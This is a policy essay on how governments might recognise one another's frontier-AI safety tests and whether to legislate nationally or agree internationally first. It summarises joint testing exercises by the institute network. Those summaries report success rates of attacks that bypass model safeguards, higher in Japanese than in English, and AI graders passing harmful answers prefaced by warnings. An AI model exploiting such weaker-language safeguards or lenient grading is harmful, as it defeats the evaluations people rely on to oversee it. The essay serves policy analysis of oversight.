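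European deference to the FAA weakened quickly after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. It then carried out its own design review and test flights, and let the aircraft return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some conditions that the FAA had not set. It also announced that it would examine future American designs more closely. The US-EU aviation safety agreement survived, probably because it had always let each side examine more when it had doubts.

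An AI regulator could end up in EASA's position. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, relied on the company's internal account. A government that accepted a foreign institute's findings would need to know which facts the institute had checked and which it had taken from the developer.

Recognition can also take a long time. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully put this into practice. They rewrote the agreement in 2017, and the FDA then assessed each EU country's inspectors separately. It accepted the last of them in July 2019, 21 years after the original deal.

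Britain and the United States came closest to recognising each other's AI safety tests in late 2024, when their institutes tested two models together. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they tested the first before Anthropic released it on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their test of the second, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

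The first of these was joint only in a loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and published biological results only from the American side. Splitting the work saves effort if each government will rely on the part it did not do. Neither government had to decide whether to do so, because no law depended on the results.

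### Minimum standards

Countries can also agree on a minimum and let each government build on it. Central banks from the leading economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks with losses. In the early 1980s, a debt crisis in Latin America showed how little capital many large banks had to absorb losses, but no government wanted to make its own banks hold more capital unless foreign banks had to do the same. In January 1987 the United States and Britain proposed a common capital rule for their banks. Other countries feared that their banks would face restrictions in New York and London, and the whole committee agreed on a rule in July 1988.

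The rule required a bank to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans therefore needed at least $8 billion. Countries had until the end of 1992 to apply it. The committee has no legal power, so each government writes the rule into its own law and enforces it.

Governments have applied the Basel rules unevenly. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with the stricter version that followed the 2008 financial crisis, while Switzerland required its largest banks to exceed the minimum. The United States relaxed some rules for medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

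Even banks that followed the same rules measured risk differently. In 2013 the committee reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 percent. A common minimum of 8 percent means less when one bank can calculate 8 percent and another 12 percent for the same loans.

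AI has no minimum this precise. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 and the four measures common to the frameworks CSIS compared set a rough minimum, but they don't specify how much testing is required. A Basel-style rule might require every developer to test for biological dangers with the safeguards off, give the model at least ten attempts at each task, and send the results to a government institute 20 days before release. Governments could review one another's enforcement and publish the grades. This would probably put only a little pressure on a lax country, since the EU kept several of the departures from the Basel rules that had earned it a bad grade.

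### Joint testing of AI models

An international network of government testing institutes has done the most practical work towards comparable AI tests. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network was renamed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and that Britain coordinates it. The network has dropped "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes.

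The network has published three joint exercises.

| Date | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Requests involving crime, privacy, copying and attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges, two for hacking | 9 | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

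In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on the same school mathematics problems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model scored 96.4 percent in the American team's test, 94.8 percent in the British team's and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean team's. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. After they corrected these differences, the score in the Singaporean team's test rose to 96.2 percent.

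The gap on a reading test was harder to dismiss because it came from the teams' deliberate choices. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a law had treated a score of 80 as a sign of danger, the same model would have crossed the line in the United States but not in the other two countries, even though no team had made a mistake.

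For the second exercise, the teams agreed beforehand on tools and instructions for the hacking tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the results easier to compare. The tests included 13,000 questions, and the British team put each one to the model ten times.

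The language tests showed that a result in English may not hold elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages. The contrast was sharpest in the Japanese team's run, where attacks that give the model conflicting instructions worked against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. If Japan had accepted an English-only test of that model's safeguards, it would have badly underestimated the danger to Japanese users.

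The teams also had trouble grading the answers. They used another AI model to judge them and then had people check them. The AI judge disagreed with the people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable. The AI judge had passed 40 of those 81, often because a warning came before the harmful content.

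People also disagreed with one another. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer gave usable instructions. The Canadian team pointed out that copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, as one request required, was legal in Canada because the copyright had expired there. Laws on weapons and hacking differ less between countries than copyright terms do, so legal differences should be a smaller problem in tests for catastrophic risks, but graders would still find it hard to decide when an answer becomes usable.

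The third exercise tested agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents handled only about 40 percent of the English tasks on fraud and leaks safely. One AI judge disagreed with human graders about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent, and they were too lenient in most languages.

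British, Australian and EU teams ran the hacking tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of test affected the success rate far more than changes to the instructions or tools. Doubling the amount of text each model could process per attempt made almost no difference, though the UK AI Security Institute cautions that this may not hold for more capable models. Both models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated what they could do.

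Seah and colleagues found that making the output more random hurt the performance of "Model E" but not "Model F". The UK AI Security Institute's summary reverses the two models. The mistake affected no decisions because this was a research exercise, but a foreign regulator that saw only the summary could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a model.

Not every member learned to test models by taking part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found from the records of all three exercises that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running any model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so wealth alone does not explain the pattern. The records may be incomplete, and either country may have preferred the role it had. Still, a country that has never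 run such a test would have to take other countries' results largely on trust.

Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the testing. This would make exercises slower and more expensive, but it would train more countries to check another country's test results.

By November 2026 the network had still published only three exercises, the last of them 16 months earlier. It has since concentrated on guidance. In February, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The network's first best-practice document followed in the summer, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep adequate logs. The 2024 teams had differed on these points, so the guidance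 is a step towards countries recognising each other's tests, though no member has to follow it.

### What recognition would need

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". The condition about methods is sensible, but the one about requirements may be too strict, because it would limit recognition to countries that already agree on how much danger to allow. The ICH shows that regulators with different requirements can still use the same evidence.

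Regulators would first have to know that they were discussing the same model. Developers may keep training a model after handing it to testers, and compression and the choice of hosting can also change a test score, according to the Singapore institute's account. A developer could give each regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For hosted models, regulators would also need to know which safeguards were in place, since a developer can vary these by country.

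The testers would also have to try comparably hard to draw out the model's abilities. On 45 of 79 hacking tasks in the third exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A report should therefore state the number of attempts, the instructions and tools used, and the time the testers spent.

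Two regulators can set different pass marks as long as they apply them to the same measurement, just as two employers can require different scores on the same language exam. But they need to agree on what counts as success. If one grader accepts a rough outline of a weapon and another requires a complete recipe, the success rates they report can't be compared.

Governments would have to inspect each other's testers in order to trust them. Each could send staff to watch the other's tests, regrade a sample of answers and occasionally repeat a whole test. The FDA assessed European inspectors country by country, which suggests that recognition should begin with a few institutes instead of the whole network. Britain's AISI would be an obvious candidate, given its experience, but it would still need inspecting because of the incident in its own hacking exercise in July.

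The last condition for recognizing a foreign test is secure access. A thorough test for biological risks requires a version of the model without safeguards and produces dangerous answers, so running it at one secure site with visiting foreign observers would be safer than sending copies of the model to ten countries. A single site would also let the host country control who could see the evidence.

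### Secret tests, rivalry and tests that age

Secrecy makes some test results almost impossible for another country to recognise. A foreign regulator can hardly rely on tests such as the NSA's classified hacking tests if it cannot see the questions or the score. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that Britain's partnership with the US government was "very robust", thanks to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement. Of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes, only Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to Five Eyes.

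The Canadian institute has proposed, in a compromise summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method as openly as possible but withhold details such as weapons-related questions and effective ways around safeguards. Foreign regulators could then judge whether the test was well designed. They would still have to trust the host about what happened during the test, unless some of their staff had clearance to read the withheld details.

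Since 2000, a group of governments has recognised each other's computer security certificates for products such as firewalls, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition to the lower levels of scrutiny, except for products tested against a specification they had written together. Governments might take a similar approach to AI, accepting each other's routine tests first and the most sensitive ones later, only where they had designed the test together.

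Rivalry is a problem even among allies. The White House's September request to hold new models back from AISI would have made joint testing before release very difficult. The Straits Times described the October reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. But the United States took no part in the third exercise, even though the exercise's hacking tests used software that CAISI had written. NIST has also said that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" within the network.

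The aviation agreement also depends on a balance that doesn't exist in AI. The United States needs Europe to accept Boeing's aircraft, and Europe needs the United States to accept Airbus's, so each has a reason to keep its own tests credible. Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so Europe and Britain would accept far more American test results than they offered in return. They can offer access to their markets and, in Britain's case, testers who find faults that others miss.

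China is outside the network, though it has set up its own institute. Recognising Chinese tests would require more trust than either side now has. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, explores how the two countries might check that each was keeping its safety commitments. Sharing warnings would be easier. Bradley could imagine telling China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. A government can take precautions over a warning it only half believes, but it would need much more confidence to let a foreign test replace its own.

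Tests also become outdated. In 2024, the network used a school mathematics test that it already considered too easy for leading models. This did not matter for a trial of methods, but it would in a real safety check. More than a year and a half passed between that exercise and the first guidance document, and an ISO standard would take longer. By comparison, Anthropic took about three months to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

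Governments could recognise institutes and methods instead of particular sets of questions, so that an institute could write harder questions without reopening the agreement. Each test result should also have an expiry date, and should lapse earlier if the developer trains the model further or a new tool makes the model much more capable.

### One biological test, three pass marks

In this hypothetical example, Britain, Japan and Canada each require a biological-risk test before release, and all three agree to let AISI run it. AISI recruits 600 people with no training in biology and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. A third have only the internet, another third also have the new model with its safeguards on, and the rest have the model with its safeguards removed. Biologists grade the plans without knowing which tools each person had.

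| Group | People who succeed | Success rate | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 of 200 | 10% | – |
| Model with safeguards | 24 of 200 | 12% | 2 points |
| Model without safeguards | 36 of 200 | 18% | 8 points |

Before the test, each regulator wrote down its pass mark, so none could change it afterwards to help or hurt a particular company. Britain uses the best estimate of the gain with safeguards on. Japan allows for chance by using the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the same gain, a range that reflects how much the result might vary from one group of volunteers to another. Canada looks at the model without safeguards because it expects somebody to get around them.

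| Country | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Best estimate with safeguards no higher than 5 points | 2 points | Allow release |
| Japan | Top of the range with safeguards no higher than 7 points | 8.1 points | Wait for more evidence |
| Canada | Best estimate without safeguards no higher than 5 points | 8 points | Refuse, or allow with conditions |

The other two regulators need AISI's full results, including those for the group that Britain's rule leaves out. If AISI had sent only a certificate that the model had passed in Britain, they would have learned almost nothing they could use.

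Japan does not have to run a new trial from scratch. If AISI tested another 120 people with only the internet and another 120 with the safeguarded model, and the success rates stayed the same, the top of the range would fall to just under 7 points and the model would pass. Japan might also ask its own institute to attack the safeguards in Japanese, because one model's defences were much weaker in that language in 2025. Those attacks would take much less work than a second trial with hundreds of volunteers.

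The Canadian regulator is concerned about what the model can do once somebody has bypassed its safeguards. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data and submit a new version. Canada could also allow hosted access for customers who prove their identity, but forbid the developer to publish the weights. Britain might then want to reconsider too, because it set its pass mark on the assumption that the safeguards will stay on.

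The shared test needs 840 volunteers, including Japan's extra 240. Three separate tests, each with only the groups its own regulator needed, would take 1,440 in total. The saving would grow if more countries joined, as long as they required the same measurements. A fourth country concerned about chemical weapons would need a different test.

Japan and Canada would also need protection against British mistakes. They could regrade 60 of the 600 plans and demand a full review if their biologists disagreed with AISI's too often. They could also keep the right to suspend sales on their own, much as EASA acted on its own when it grounded the 737 MAX. If a laboratory-planning tool released four months later made the model far more helpful, the old result would lapse in all three countries, and AISI would have to repeat the test with the tool.

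## Should countries legislate first or agree internationally first?

Countries can reasonably legislate first on duties that impose little burden, such as reporting risks and giving testers access to models, because they lose little if no other country follows. A duty that could reduce a country's trade or its lead in AI, such as a long wait before release, is better suited to an international agreement, or to a law that takes effect only when other countries pass matching ones. Britain is seeking an agreement first, but its plan depends heavily on the United States and China, which have so far agreed to little beyond holding talks with each other.

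### The case for legislating first

One legislature can usually act faster than twenty governments. California's SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the governor vetoed SB 1047. But the EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to having enforceable duties for the largest models, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI safety law.

International agreements often take even longer because countries then have to write them into national law. If the G20 agreed on safeguards in November 2027 and Britain took another year to legislate, compulsory British tests would begin in late 2028. A developer that released a new version every three months, roughly the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, would release seven or eight before then.

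Supporters of national laws also expect them to build testing capacity, but the record is mixed. Britain built its testing institute, AISI, without a law, and the EU still has too few testers despite having one. Capacity depends on money and access to models, so a law helps mainly if it secures these. New York's law, for example, charges developers to fund its new office.

A law can give negotiators something to trade. In 2008 the EU decided to charge airlines for their carbon emissions from 2012, including on flights to and from other continents. China, India and the United States objected. In November 2012 the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree a worldwide scheme, which it did in 2016. The EU's law probably hastened that agreement, but the worldwide scheme was weaker. A small country would have had much less influence, because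 airlines could have managed without its airports.

Finally, a national law can show rivals that a country is serious about restraint, especially if the law is hard to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Chinese official who had treated the order as a lasting commitment would have been wrong. The law must also require developers to give something up. A rule that they publish documents they already publish gives a rival almost no evidence that the country would hold back a profitable model.

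### The case for agreeing first

Governments that agree first may avoid writing incompatible rules. That risk looks smaller than it did, because national rules have grown more alike. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments are concentrating on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It argues that civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps instead of a comprehensive treaty.

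The article overstates the agreement. American state laws mostly leave out manipulation, and some of the article's evidence for testing before release comes from voluntary arrangements and the frameworks of organisations such as Shanghai AI Lab and the Emirati company G42. But the rules overlap enough that one more national law on reporting or testing would be unlikely to make compliance impossible. The worst conflicts arise when two governments make competing claims on the same model, as when the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Governments would have to agree on who tests when to prevent such conflicts, because general principles would not be enough.

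An agreement could also protect an importing country's access to American models, but only if the United States accepted limits on its own export controls. Companies' promises to keep selling would not be enough, since the June directive overrode Anthropic's wishes.

The last argument is that agreement removes the fear of falling behind a rival, but it does so only if each side can check what the other is doing. Two governments that promised to test their models but could not detect cheating would have almost as much reason to worry as before.

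Waiting for agreement also has a political disadvantage. If Britain promises to legislate only after the G20 agrees, any member that dislikes testing can delay British law by withholding its consent. Members may also agree on a text too weak to require anything new, which companies could then cite as the international standard when a government proposed something stricter.

### The Manchester Compact

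Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced in September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he compared the task with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

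On 30 November he gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees. The official announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four areas for a "Manchester Compact":

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
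- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four requires testing before release or gives a government the power to block a release. The third could lead to compulsory outside testing, the third rung of the ladder in the first section, but a country could also claim to meet it through the kind of voluntary access AISI already has. Much will depend on the standards AISI was due to publish for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

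Burnham told the committee that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to the transcript published by Byrne, he also said that people in the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He presented the four principles as the start of a conversation and said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom.

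When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that AI's progress could require governments to start applying safeguards before then. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

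That admission weakens the case for waiting. If the danger requires action in mid-2027, some governments will have to act without an agreement, and they will do it better if they have already drafted the law and hired the testers. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

The comparison with 2008 also supports legislating first. The G20 coordinated the response, but its members already had banking laws, supervisors and a committee in Basel that had been setting common rules for two decades. They were tightening a system that national governments had built. Britain and most other members have no frontier AI law to tighten. Governments in 2008 also had a shared reason to act because the damage had already happened, and a warning about future AI may not give them one.

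### What the United States and China want

The American government opposes new international bodies to oversee AI. Before the Miami summit, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up any (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Hours before Burnham called for global standards at the UN in September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

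Britain may be able to work around this objection. It is asking for common standards and offering other countries help from AISI, neither of which requires a new body. An agreement to send inspectors to American data centres would be much harder for Washington to accept.

China's president, Xi Jinping, said during a visit to Washington in September that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). This is close to the first area of the Manchester Compact. The fourth may be harder for China because Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), and bad actors can download open models too.

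The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes separate statements in which both countries agreed on further talks about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

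A communication channel between the US and Chinese governments is useful but modest. It lets one government warn the other that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control, for example, and explain that an attack was not deliberate. It does not oblige either to test a model or delay a release. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments had already been moving further apart over the summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

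In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain's plan needs both countries on board. It does if the aim is to slow a race between them. A smaller agreement could still improve reporting and give importing countries more bargaining power, but it would cover few of the places where developers build frontier models. Britain also faces difficulties at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, mentions disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies.

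### Two institutions that build on national laws

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would turn national rules into common standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help members share in AI's benefits. It would grow in stages out of the joint work of government testing institutes. To penalise non-compliance, members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless the agency had found that country compliant.

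Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose laws and regulators met a minimum standard, and leave the regulators to supervise developers. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified ones if the goods' supply chains involved AI, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries.

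| | Belfield's agency | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Developers, training runs and data centres | A country's laws and its regulator |
| How it detects cheating | Remote checks on chips, usage reports, later inspections | Reviews of how well the regulator works |
| Penalty | Loss of advanced chips | Loss of export markets, and possibly of chips |
| What it could miss | Training on unregistered chips | A secret run in a country with good laws |

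Suppose a developer in a member country secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it without the required tests. The run uses 50,000 of the country's 200,000 advanced chips for about four months.

Belfield's agency might catch the training run itself by sending small computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with training would respond late. If the agency tested 20 chips during those four months, it would have a 99.7 percent chance of reaching at least one chip used in the secret run. A late response would not reveal what the chip was working on, so the agency would have to compare the response with the notices and usage reports it had received, and then perhaps send inspectors.

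Smuggled chips would never receive a puzzle, so Belfield wants a register of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from six companies, and random audits of the firms that make, sell and use them. Skipped tests are easier to discover than secret training because, once a model was on sale, the agency could check whether its developer had notified the government and given outside assessors access.

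The country's own government would be expected to act first, by stopping the developer. If it refused, the other members would cut off its supply of advanced chips until it complied. Belfield argues that the threat is serious because chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date. But the penalty works mainly as a deterrent, because a country could keep using the chips it had, so a cutoff might take a year or more to do harm, and it would not recall a model whose weights were already public.

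Finding a violation does not always stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Certification would probably miss the secret run while it was happening. Reviewers would come every year or two to check whether the regulator had enough staff and could inspect data centres, and a developer can deceive even a competent regulator. After the release, the organisation would ask why the regulator had failed and whether it had punished the developer. If the answers were poor, the organisation could set a deadline for improvements and then withdraw the country's certificate.

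Aviation has a similar system. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the FAA restored Mexico's rating. The limited penalty gave Mexico a reason to improve without stopping travel between the two countries. An AI organisation could likewise start by barring only new models from the offending country.

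Certified countries would find it easier to restrict an uncertified country's hosted AI services than its goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an untested model helped to design a car. They could ban the services or forbid their banks and hospitals to use them.

Both designs would be hard to apply to the largest powers. If the United States broke the rules, other members would have to give up American chips or customers to punish it, and few would. China already faces controls on advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them adds little. Offering to relax the controls in return for verified compliance might achieve more, as Belfield suggests. But he expects American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over the controls to keep China out, leaving an agency of US allies.

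The agency would harmonise national rules and certification would grade them, so neither can do much until some countries legislate. This is a practical reason to start with national laws, as long as legislators leave room to adjust definitions and reporting formats later.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their AI rules and use the supply of chips to attract other members. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Compatible safety standards would reduce the work for companies and let regulators learn from one another. Members would also defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes every country will eventually join.

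This could start sooner than a global treaty because it needs only governments that already trust one another. The White House's request about British testers showed that even this trust has limits.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a pathogen designed with AI would spread to members and non-members alike. A closed group could not verify what outside developers were doing, and countries that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to obey them. Ryan points out that governments designed the nuclear inspection system for rivals as well as friends, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying AI safety. Ryan also notes that poorer countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed.

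China would be the most important country missing from a coalition. The coalition could slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but it could not inspect their work or stop people from downloading their models. China could in theory join by meeting the coalition's standards, but its government is unlikely to accept the requirement to reject AI-powered repression.

Ryan partly concedes that his alternative, a body open to everyone, can take years to reach agreement and still fail. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A coalition could reduce the problem by offering two kinds of membership. Full members would share chips and defence, while a rival that accepted only the safety rules and inspections would get smaller benefits, such as limited chip sales. Inspectors could then inspect Chinese laboratories even if the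 argument about Chinese politics remained unsettled.

### Laws that depend on what other countries do

A country can also legislate now but make the start of a duty depend on what other countries do. The importing countries' law described earlier, for example, would take effect only once countries with a minimum share of the world economy had joined. A country that builds frontier AI could have its duty begin when a single rival's does.

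Such a law changes the rival's incentives. In the earlier example, each of two countries gains $3 billion if both test their models, and a country that skips the tests while the other runs them gains $4 billion. The table shows what the rival gains.

| The first country's law | If the rival tests | If the rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the rival does | $3 billion | $4 billion |
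| Test only if the rival does | $3 billion | Nothing |

The rival does better by skipping the tests under the first law, but by testing under the second, because it can no longer take advantage of the first country's caution. A conditional law could therefore succeed where merely setting an example would fail. This depends on the rival believing that the law will operate automatically and on the first country being able to verify that the rival is testing.

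A law that takes effect only when other countries match it protects nobody until they do, which may never happen. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, so the higher target never applied. The word "comparable" was too open to dispute, so an AI law would need to define a match, for example as an enforceable duty to let an independent tester examine the same dangers before release.

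A law can instead apply at once and end when a treaty begins. Britain has taxed the revenue of large digital companies since April 2020, and it promised to drop the tax once an international solution was in place. Governments missed their June 2024 target for signing the treaty meant to provide that solution, and the tax continued. This design is better for a safety law because the public stays protected if negotiations are delayed.

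Britain could combine the two methods in one act:

| Duty | When it would start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Report risks and incidents; give AISI access | On a fixed date in 2027 | When a treaty with equivalent duties takes effect |
| Wait up to 30 days for tests before every release | When the EU or the United States adopts a matching duty | When a treaty replaces it, or if the partner repeals its own |
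| Power to delay a model after a finding of severe danger | On a fixed date in 2027 | Only by a vote in Parliament |

Without the equivalence condition, a weak treaty could abolish a stronger national law. The Illinois law has a similar safeguard. The second row also protects Britain if a partner changes its mind, though Parliament would need evidence that the partner was actually enforcing its law.

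Parliament could set a date on which the waiting period would start even without a partner. That would guarantee some protection, but it would weaken the incentive in the earlier example, since a foreign government could wait for the date and then leave Britain to test alone. Parliament could instead require a vote on that date, after ministers had reported on the danger and the progress of negotiations.
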